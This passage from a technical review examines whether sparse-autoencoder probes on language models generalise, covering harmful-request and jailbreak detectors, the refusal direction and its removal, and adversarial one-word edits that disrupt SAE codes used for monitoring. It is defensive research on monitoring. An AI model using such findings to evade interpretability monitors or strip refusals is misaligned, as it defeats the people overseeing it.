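Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose the best method for each task, both with and without SAE probes among the candidates, so that test results would not influence the choice. When training data were plentiful, they selected an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes gave no overall advantage with scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data either.

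Dictionaries of 16,000 to a million latents gave almost the same scores, so a shortage of latents was probably not the problem on familiar text. Eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 also scored much alike on Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. All eight use one-pass encoders, so the comparison does not measure the amortisation gap.

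For eight of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on the ordinary data and tested them on 300 altered examples:

| Task | Change at test |
|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability; logical entailment | Harder examples from the GLUE-X benchmark |
| Presence of "living room", "social security" or "control group" | Another language |
| Sex, nationality or occupation of a historical figure | Altered names, or cartoon characters |

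The SAE here had 131,000 latents, about 114 of them active at a time. Probes on its latents often did worse on the altered examples than logistic regression on the raw activations.

### A latent that responds only to English

In the "living room" task, a single latent detected mentions of living rooms with an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated "living room" into 15 languages, the latent activated most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French.

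They had suspected that the probes relied on accidental patterns in the training data. To test this on three of the tasks, they took the eight latents that best separated the classes, asked one language model to describe each, and asked another to rank the descriptions by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on altered text by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for entailment, but did not help with identifying politicians. These gains were far smaller than the loss caused by the change of text.

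In the "living room" task, none of the eight latents had an AUC above 0.65 on French text, so removing the irrelevant ones could not have helped much. But all eight were selected for their responses to English text. If the dictionary also has a latent for the French phrase, the English training sentences would probably not activate it, so the classifier could not have learned to use it.

The English latent's failure on French could come from the encoder, the dictionary or the language model. A toy example shows how to tell these apart. Let c, e and f be perpendicular unit vectors that represent living rooms, English and French. The English phrase has the activation c + e and the French phrase has c + f. The SAE was trained only on English text.

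Suppose first that the dictionary contains c. An encoder row of (c + e)/2 with a JumpReLU threshold of 0.75 gives the right strengths on English text. The English phrase scores 1 and passes the threshold, so the encoder outputs 1. Other English words score 0.5, so it outputs 0. The French phrase also scores 0.5, so the encoder misses it.

Alternatively, the atom may have tilted towards English, becoming (c + e)/√2. If the encoder copies this atom and has a threshold of 1, it again detects the English phrase and misses the French one. Or the model may represent French living rooms in a completely different direction.

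| Cause of the failure | Encoder, French phrase | Sparse coding with λ = 0.1, French phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder relies on signs of English | 0 | 0.9 |
| Atom has tilted towards English | 0 | 0.61 |
| Model uses another direction for French | 0 | 0 |

Only the solver's output differs across the three cases. With the tilted atom, the solver gives the latent a strength of 1.31 on the English phrase, more than twice its strength on the French one. Kantamneni and colleagues reported only the encoder's output. Running a solver on their 15 translations would be an easy first test, although overlaps among 131,000 atoms would make the results less clear than in this example.

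A small forum study, *Low resourced languages get jailbroken more*, reports a more extreme change. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, one latent predicted refusals in English but the absence of refusals in Japanese. The English result had a p-value of 0.014, which would be weak evidence if the author chose the latent from thousands.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how to detect when a user asks a chatbot for something harmful, a task closer to real safety monitoring. This is difficult because users may add a jailbreak, text designed to get around the model's refusals. Harmless requests can also contain alarming words, as when someone asks how many words are in a dangerous instruction.

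The training data combined harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Some harmful prompts included one of four jailbreaks, and some were made harmless by asking the model only to count the words or ignore the instruction. The unfamiliar test set used different sources, two new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 unfamiliar ones.

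A linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on training and validation data and 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE latent could not even fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

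Some of the loss arose before the classifier had selected any latents. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, which combine all the active latents. Compared with probes on the original activations, their AUC was lower by these amounts:

| SAE | Training | Familiar test | Unfamiliar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

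A drop from 0.999 to 0.951 raises the chance of ranking a harmful prompt below a harmless one from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. The reconstruction therefore loses information about harmful intent that matters mainly on unfamiliar prompts, probably because other cues are enough on familiar ones.

The dictionary may have no atoms for the missing information, or it may have atoms that the encoder fails to activate. Replacing the encoder while keeping the dictionary frozen would help distinguish these explanations, but Smith and colleagues do not report this test. Fine-tuning recovered about a fifth of the 0.048, but it could have done so by changing either the encoder or the dictionary.

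Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so even a perfect SAE might not give a good sparse probe. The SAE may represent the relevant concepts poorly or lack some of them. It may also represent misleading cues as clearly as useful ones, in which case a sparse classifier would be no more likely to rely on the useful ones.

The SAE helped the linear probe by exposing a flaw in the training data. When Smith and colleagues inspected the SAE's latents, they found that one for question marks separated the classes well because only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed such differences before the final comparison, which also stopped the linear probe from learning them.

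Linear probes do not always transfer this well. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that Fomin (2026) found that classifiers of malicious prompts lost 8 to 16 points of AUC (on a scale of 100) on datasets left out of training, and that dataset-specific shortcuts in SAE features did not explain the loss.

A detector with a high AUC can also have problems with its alarm threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another. On an independent set of prompts, its probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

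### Recognising unanswerable questions

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested detectors for a more abstract concept, whether a model has enough information to answer a question. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 latents. They selected the individual latents that best predicted answerability on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, then fitted a scale and an offset for each. The baseline was a linear probe trained on the same examples.

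At layer 31, the best latents had an accuracy of about 0.8 on SQuAD, compared with 0.9 for the linear probe. On other data the results varied widely:

- On IDK, a dataset with questions in the style of SQuAD, a few latents matched the linear probe.
- On equations, where the unanswerable ones contained an undefined variable, several latents and the probe did well.
- On questions about the ages of people, only some of whom were celebrities, a few latents did well but the linear probe did badly.
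- On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages, the latents did badly.

At layer 20, the latents chosen on SQuAD generally transferred worse. But when Heindrich and colleagues searched the same SAE using the other datasets, they found different latents that worked well for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrities. The failure on those datasets came from choosing latents on SQuAD alone, not from the encoder or the dictionary.

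But those latents may not represent answerability in general. A latent that responds to famous names would do well on the celebrity questions but be useless for equations. The dictionary may lack an atom for the general concept, or the model may have no single direction for it.

Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on other datasets the combinations did no better than the best single latent. In the main version of this test, Heindrich and colleagues used each latent's score before the activation function, so the encoder's thresholds cannot explain the lack of improvement. Cross-talk in the scores could.

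Using BoolQ as the labelled data for selecting latents and training probes could also make results much worse on all the datasets. BoolQ's unanswerable examples pair a question with a passage from a similar example, so they cover only one way a question can be unanswerable.

### Concepts missing from the training text

Research on refusals gives more direct evidence about the dictionary. Chat models refuse harmful requests partly through one direction in their activations, and removing it makes them comply more often. Researchers estimate this direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones.

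Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested whether SAEs could represent this direction. They trained two ReLU SAEs on activations from Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. For one they used text from the Pile, and for the other LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings.

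| Training text | Test text | Active latents | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.4% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 74.2% |

On each kind of text, the SAE trained on the other kind explained about 6 or 7 percentage points less variance, even though it used more latents.

The difference was much larger for the refusal direction. Kissane and colleagues rebuilt this direction from a limited number of atoms, refitting the coefficients by least squares. They needed more than 32 atoms from the Pile SAE to do better than a single atom from the chat SAE. They chose the atoms by how much the encoder's codes differed between harmful and harmless prompts, so a poor encoder may have contributed to this result.

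They also compared the refusal direction with every atom in each dictionary, without using the encoder, and found a much closer match in the chat SAE. Better inference might find a combination of fewer than 32 atoms in the Pile dictionary, but it could not add the single closely matching atom that the dictionary lacks.

Kissane and colleagues think the reason is that harmful instructions are much rarer in the Pile than general text about harm. The atom closest to the refusal direction in the Pile SAE belonged to a latent that often responded to words such as "bomb", while the closest one in the chat SAE belonged to a latent that mostly responded at the end of a harmful request. Removing the chat SAE's atom from the model's activations prevented refusals slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself.

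The training text even mattered more than which model produced the activations. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained JumpReLU SAEs only on medical questions and answers, using about 50 million tokens. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, these SAEs explained 15 to 20 per cent more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs. The models also predicted text better when reconstructions from these SAEs replaced the models' activations than when Gemma Scope reconstructions did.

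Shrinkage was minimal in both groups of SAEs, so it does not explain the difference. A linear map also predicted less of the medical SAEs' remaining error than of Gemma Scope's. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby take this as a sign that the medical SAEs had learned features that Gemma Scope lacked. But a linear map can also predict errors caused by a one-pass encoder, as explained earlier for Gemma 2 9B, so a better encoder could have produced the same change.

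Some of the improvement may also come from the regular format of the medical data. The main experiments do not test detectors or use any other kind of text, so they cannot show whether medical SAEs make better monitors.

### Why retraining does not identify the cause

Retraining an SAE on new text replaces both its dictionary and its encoder, so if retraining fixes a failure, either could have caused it. Finding out which requires a test such as replacing the encoder while keeping the dictionary frozen.

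In the experiment by Kissane and colleagues, the Pile SAE explained 75.4 per cent of the variance on chat text and the chat SAE explained 81.2 per cent. A solver using the Pile dictionary and 75 latents might explain about 81 per cent if the encoder were the only problem, but would still explain only about 75 per cent if the problem were entirely in the dictionary. Retraining the whole SAE gives 81 per cent in both cases.

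Solvers usually improve reconstruction on familiar text too, so the encoder is responsible for the additional failure on chat text only to the extent that the solver helps more there than on the Pile. Researchers could also freeze the dictionary trained on the Pile and retrain only the encoder on chat text. Any improvement would then come from the encoder.

Retraining can change an SAE's features even when the data stay the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs. ReLU SAEs, the type Kissane and colleagues used, were more consistent than TopK SAEs. Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE on each dataset, so chance may have affected their exact numbers,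 but it probably does not explain the difference between one atom and more than 32.

None of these studies reports a frozen-dictionary swap on unfamiliar text, and there may be no published example. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used only familiar data in their tests on real activations, and they note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language.

In the closest example, which Kissane and colleagues describe, neverix and colleagues used inference-time optimisation to express the refusal direction of Phi-3 Mini, another small chat model, in terms of SAE latents. They had to combine latents to influence refusals about as well as the original direction did. However, they decomposed one averaged direction rather than individual activations from unfamiliar prompts.

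Replacing the encoder with a solver would also help to interpret unexpected codes. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses SAEs to argue that language models infer concepts unrelated to the input when the text is unfamiliar. But an encoder that activates the wrong latents on unfamiliar text could give the same impression. If the unexpected latents disappeared with the solver, the encoder would be their more likely source.

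### Where SAE features did transfer

SAE features have transferred well in some tests. Heindrich and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Bricken and colleagues in which SAE features trained to detect prompts related to biological weapons also worked in other languages in some settings. Heindrich and colleagues point out that this task depends mostly on vocabulary, and that mismatched text formats could reduce performance.

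Bricken and colleagues also found a slight overall advantage for SAE probes over their baselines. They used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, rather than its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes beat a last-token baseline on 19.6 per cent of datasets, up from 2.2 per cent. But the figure fell to 8.7 per cent when the baseline could also combine information from several tokens, so much of the apparent advantage came from reading the whole prompt.

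Kantamneni and colleagues found one latent that was less affected by errors in the training labels than the other detectors. The dataset contained sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the original labels. On the disputed sentences, the latent matched the majority vote much better than logistic regression did. A classifier trained on wrong labels can learn the mistakes, but the SAE learned this latent without any labels.

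### SAEs in monitoring

Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritised fundamental SAE research in 2025, partly because of its results on harmful requests. Smith and colleagues still recommended SAEs for investigating unexpected model behaviour and finding flaws in datasets, and saw some promise in using them to audit models. They favoured linear probes for monitoring advanced models with little compute. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) cites a 2026 paper called *Building production-ready probes for Gemini*, a title which suggests that probes for Google's main models have moved closer to practical use.

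SAE-based detectors have also been used in production. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) cites a 2025 report on how the interpretability company Goodfire and the Japanese internet company Rakuten use SAE probes to detect personally identifiable information.

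## Are adversarial inputs harder on an encoder than on per-input inference?

Per-input inference resists some small changes to an activation better than a one-pass encoder does, but it is far more sensitive to others when the dictionary atoms overlap strongly. In early vision experiments, networks with sparse coding layers were harder to fool than feed-forward ones, but later tests found them vulnerable to attackers who knew the whole network. In language models, changing a single word can alter much of an SAE's code. Those measurements cover only one-pass encoders, so they do not show whether codes from per-input inference would change less.

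### Why competition might help

With a ReLU encoder, an attacker can raise an active latent's output by pushing the activation along that latent's encoder row, whatever else the input contains. The push also changes every other active latent whose row isn't orthogonal to that one.

A solver fits all the coefficients jointly, so the part of the activation that one atom explains isn't also credited to another (explaining away). Each coefficient therefore depends on the whole input. Suppose two atoms of length one have inner product ρ and both latents are on. If the activation moves by ε along the first atom, the solver and an encoder whose rows copy the atoms both raise latent 1 by ε, but the encoder also raises latent 2 by ρε, while the solver leaves it unchanged.

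Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, gave this argument a geometric form. They considered the set of all inputs that produce the same output from one latent. For a one-pass encoder, this set is flat and perpendicular to the encoder row, so adding anything perpendicular to the row doesn't change the latent's output. For the locally competitive algorithm, the set usually curves away from the origin, so the output falls as the input moves perpendicular to the latent's atom. To raise the latent, an attacker therefore has to make the input look more like the atom. Paiton and colleagues predicted that successful attacks would need changes a person could recognise.

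### Tests in vision

Paiton and colleagues first compared sparse coding with linear latents that had identical weights. For each latent, they counted how many of 100,000 small patches of natural images produced at least half of its maximum output. Fewer patches activated sparse coding latents that strongly, and those patches matched the latents' atoms more closely. Because the weights were the same, the difference came from inference.

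Paiton and colleagues' adversarial test was less well controlled. They trained classifiers on MNIST digits and on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. One version of each network had an ordinary feed-forward first layer, and the other had a sparse coding layer trained without labels. Both had equal numbers of trainable weights, similar accuracy and matched confidence. They then changed each of 10,000 test images until the classifier was 90 per cent confident in a randomly chosen wrong label, and measured the squared size of the change.

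In all but one comparison, it took a larger average change to an image to make the sparse coding network misclassify it. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 and with deeper classifiers. On MNIST, the altered digits often resembled the wrong label, as predicted. But the two networks' first layers had learned different weights, one from labels and the other from reconstruction, so some of the advantage may have come from better features. A fairer test would have compared the sparse coding layer with a one-pass encoder that used the same dictionary.

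A later paper, *LCANets* (2022), reported less encouraging results after adding sparse coding layers to convolutional image classifiers. These classifiers handled corrupted images better than standard networks did, but the paper found that sparse coding layers are "not very robust" to attackers with full knowledge of the network. Teti's slides for *LCANets* list the work of Paiton and colleagues among earlier studies whose attacks used little or no knowledge of the sparse coding layer. That description fits poorly, since Paiton and colleagues say they followed the gradient of the network's own loss.

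Sparse coding can still add to other defences. In *LCANets*, sparse coding made adversarially trained networks more robust. *LCANets++* (2023), which uses several sparse coding layers in an audio classifier, reports fewer errors on perturbed recordings and under attack.

### When atoms overlap strongly

Competition makes a solver more sensitive to changes that distinguish two similar atoms. Take two atoms that overlap by 0.95, as near-duplicates in a large dictionary might:

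d₁ = (0.987, 0.158), d₂ = (0.987, −0.158)

The activation (1, 0) lies halfway between them. Sparse coding with λ = 0.1 gives each latent a strength of 0.455. The table shows how far the whole code moves when the activation moves by 0.1:

| Direction of the change | Encoder with copied atoms | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|
| Along d₁ | 0.138 | 0.100 |
| Along (1, 0), which both atoms share | 0.140 | 0.072 |
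| Along (0, 1), which separates the atoms | 0.022 | 0.447 |

In the last row, the solver's code moves from (0.455, 0.455) to (0.771, 0.139), 20 times as far as the encoder's code. A slightly larger input change, 0.144, would turn latent 2 off. For two atoms with overlap ρ, the solver amplifies this kind of change by 1/(1 − ρ) relative to the encoder. The factor is only 1.1 for an overlap of 0.1, so near-duplicate atoms are the main danger.

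The encoder's code is steadier than the solver's here, but it is wrong. It gives both latents a strength of 0.987, which makes the reconstruction almost twice as long as the activation. If the atoms represent different features, the correct code has to change quickly between them. An encoder with weights that separate these two atoms would be just as sensitive as the solver.

The ℓ1 solution changes gradually, but a method that selects a fixed number of atoms can switch abruptly from one atom to another. With k = 1, orthogonal matching pursuit chooses d₁ for the activation (1, 0.001) and d₂ for (1, −0.001). A TopK encoder with copied atoms does the same. The jump comes from limiting the number of active latents, so replacing a TopK encoder with a greedy solver would not remove it.

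### A bound on how far the code can move

Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, proved a stability bound for ℓ1 sparse coding. If the activation y changes by a vector v of length at most ν, then

‖s(y + v) − s(y)‖ ≤ ν / √(1 − δ)

The bound depends on two conditions:

- **Overlap.** Every set of up to s atoms must satisfy the restricted isometry property with a constant δ below 1. Strong overlaps push δ towards 1 and make the bound weak.
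- **Margin.** At the solution, an active atom's dot product with the residual has absolute value λ, and no inactive atom's exceeds λ. All but s atoms must fall short of λ by more than 2ν, so that the change cannot bring them into the code.

Sulam and colleagues call the margin an "encoder gap", but it is unrelated to the amortisation gap. Their encoder is the solver itself.

For the two near-duplicates, δ is 0.95 and there are no other atoms to exclude. The bound for a change of 0.1 is 0.447, which equals the movement in the last row of the table.

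A larger s lets the bound cover larger changes to the activation but loosens the limit on how far the code can move. In the first toy dictionary, with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (1, 0) has the code (0.9, 0, 0) at λ = 0.1. The third atom's inner product with the residual is 0.04 below λ, and the second's is 0.1 below. With s = 1, the bound covers changes smaller than 0.02 and guarantees that the code moves no further than the activation. With s = 2, it covers changes up to 0.05, but the code may move 2.2 times as far as the activation, because the second and third atoms have an inner product of 0.8.

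The guarantee cannot cover changes larger than λ/2 for any s, because the margin cannot exceed λ. Raising λ extends the guarantee but makes the code cruder. Computing δ is intractable for a large dictionary, so a simple substitute is (s − 1)μ, where μ is again the largest overlap between two atoms. For a dictionary of 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, this substitute gives a guarantee for at most 52 atoms, even if the overlaps are as small as possible. A single pair of atoms with an overlap of 0.95 reduces that limit to two.

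The bound was useful on a smaller problem, MNIST with 256 atoms. Sulam and colleagues used it to guarantee about as many correct classifications as randomised smoothing, a general defence that averages a classifier's answers over noisy copies of the input.

A ReLU encoder has a simpler bound that needs no margin. Its code moves by at most ν times the largest singular value of W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. If the rows of W copy the 16,384 atoms, this value is at least 2.7. JumpReLU and TopK encoders have no comparable bound because their codes can jump.

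### How stable SAE codes are in language models

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) measured how much codes change after a one-word edit to a short text. They compared the most active latents before and after the edit, using JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 and TopK SAEs on Llama 3 8B.

Replacing one word with a synonym left only 66 to 73 per cent of the original latents in place. The strongest latents, which Li and colleagues tracked individually, stayed on, so most of the turnover was probably among weaker ones. Edits chosen to disrupt the code left only about 20 to 30 per cent of the original latents in place and could often turn off strong ones too.

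Li and colleagues also checked whether the edits had changed the model's own representation. They trained linear probes on the raw activations to detect a broad property of each text, such as whether it was positive or about business. After the adversarial edits, the probes' miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues conclude that the SAE codes are fragile even where the model's representation is stable.

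The probes support only part of that conclusion. Each probe measures a single direction, so it would miss even a large change in the activation along other directions. A synonym can also carry slightly different features, so even a perfect code would change somewhat. To isolate the encoder's effect, one could keep the dictionary fixed and use a per-input solver to compute codes for the original and edited activations. If the solver's two codes were closer together than the encoder's, the difference would be due to the encoder. But if the dictionary has many near-duplicate atoms, the solver's codes could be further apart than the encoder's.

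### Why unfamiliar text activates more latents

*At the Edge of Understanding* examines how the number of active latents changes on unfamiliar text. Its cleanest experiment used a small version of GPT-2 trained from scratch on simple children's stories without typos. The model read one character at a time, so typos did not change how the text was divided into tokens. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30 per cent more distinct latents were active at some point in the text.

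A larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed a similar pattern. When 75 per cent of the words in a set of exam questions had typos, its accuracy fell from 53.7 to 46.3 per cent and about 10 per cent more latents were active.

The paper also tested 9,938 jailbreak prompts on Llama, of which 4,571 succeeded. It selected the 100 latents most correlated with success and found that, on average, 10.2 of them were active at the end of a successful prompt and 5.3 at the end of a failed one. Some difference was almost inevitable because the latents were selected for this correlation. The total number of active latents, a fairer measure, was also higher for successful jailbreaks. But the comparison included no harmless prompts, so it does not show that jailbreaks activate more latents than ordinary text.

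The paper attributes the extra latents to the model, but the encoder or the dictionary could also be responsible. A solver's results on the same activations would help to separate the three explanations:

| Why the encoder activates more latents | Solver's active latents | Solver's error |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents more known features | More than usual | About normal |
| Cross-talk turns on the wrong latents | About normal | About normal |
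| The dictionary lacks the right atoms | Usually more | Often higher |

The typos also made the model less accurate, so the model certainly contributes to the effect. It may represent several possible readings of a misspelt word, or the misspelling itself. The count for the children's stories covers every latent active anywhere in the text, so it could also rise because misspelt words vary more than correct ones.

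The dictionary is another likely cause in the small model, because the SAE also trained on text without typos. Missing atoms would explain why reconstruction error rose along with the number of latents, but a poor encoder could too. Retraining the SAE from three other random starting points gave nearly identical results, so they are probably not an accident of one dictionary, but all the SAEs had the same kind of encoder and training text.

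One of the paper's experiments suggests that the codes do reflect something that affects the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning moved Llama's codes on successful jailbreaks towards the average code on failed ones. On 1,988 new prompts, the jailbreaks' success rate fell from 46 to 7 per cent, with almost no loss of general accuracy. However, the average code on failed jailbreaks includes any latents that represent refusal, so fine-tuning could have restored refusals by strengthening those latents, even if the extra latents had not caused the jailbreaks.

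### Reconstruction error as a warning

*At the Edge of Understanding* also proposes a score for flagging unfamiliar inputs:

F = ‖y − ŷ‖² / m + Σ sᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here m is the median reconstruction error on the training data, and pᵢ is the fraction of training examples on which latent i is active. The first term rises when the SAE reconstructs the activation badly, and the second rises when latents that are usually off become active.

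The paper used this score to separate clean stories from stories with typos in the small GPT-2 model. It compared the result with two standard measures, the entropy of the model's predictions and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the training average relative to the usual variation. The scores below are AUCs:

| Measure | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
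|---|---|---|
| SAE score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The SAE score works well, but much of the signal is available without an SAE. These results also do not show how well reconstruction error works alone. As the formula is written, the error term is about 1 on a typical training input, so the other term would make up nearly all of the average score of 528. But if m is the average error per activation entry, the error term is about 512, because the activation has 512 entries, and it makes up nearly all of the score.

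### How a wrong code can have low error

Reconstruction error shows whether the chosen atoms add up to the activation, not whether they are the right atoms. Suppose a dictionary contains three perpendicular atoms, and unfamiliar text introduces a new feature that points equally along all three:

y = (0.577, 0.577, 0.577)

Sparse coding with λ = 0.1 returns (0.477, 0.477, 0.477) and leaves 3 per cent of the squared length unexplained. The code indicates three familiar features when the input contains one new feature. Three familiar features at strength 0.577 would have produced the same activation, so no score computed from this activation alone could distinguish the two cases.

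Choosing the wrong one of two near-duplicate latents also barely affects reconstruction, so an attack that switches between them could change an important latent while the error stays low.

### Disagreement between encoder and solver

A monitor could also compare the encoder's code with a solver's. Measuring the amortisation gap requires neither labels nor the true features. This proposal is based on the definition of the gap, not on a detection experiment.

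In the earlier example with atoms 120 degrees apart and λ = 0.1, the gap is 0.095 on the training pair d₁ + d₂ and 0.32 on the new pair d₂ + d₃, for which the encoder returns no active latents. Reconstruction error would also reveal that failure. But if an encoder returned (1, 2, 2) for the new pair, the reconstruction error would be zero, while the gap would still be 0.32 because the solver can find a much sparser code for the activation.

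Comparing the encoder with the solver cannot reveal a fault they share. In the example with three perpendicular atoms, a ReLU encoder that uses copies of the atoms as its weights, with offsets of −0.1, returns exactly the solver's code, so the gap is zero even though the dictionary lacks the new feature.

A detector would also have to allow for normal disagreement, since the encoder and solver choose partly different latents even on familiar data. Comparing their losses rather than their sets of active latents would give less weight to harmless swaps between near-duplicates, but could miss a swap that matters. The alarm threshold would have to be based on the range of gaps on familiar text, and every check would require running the solver.
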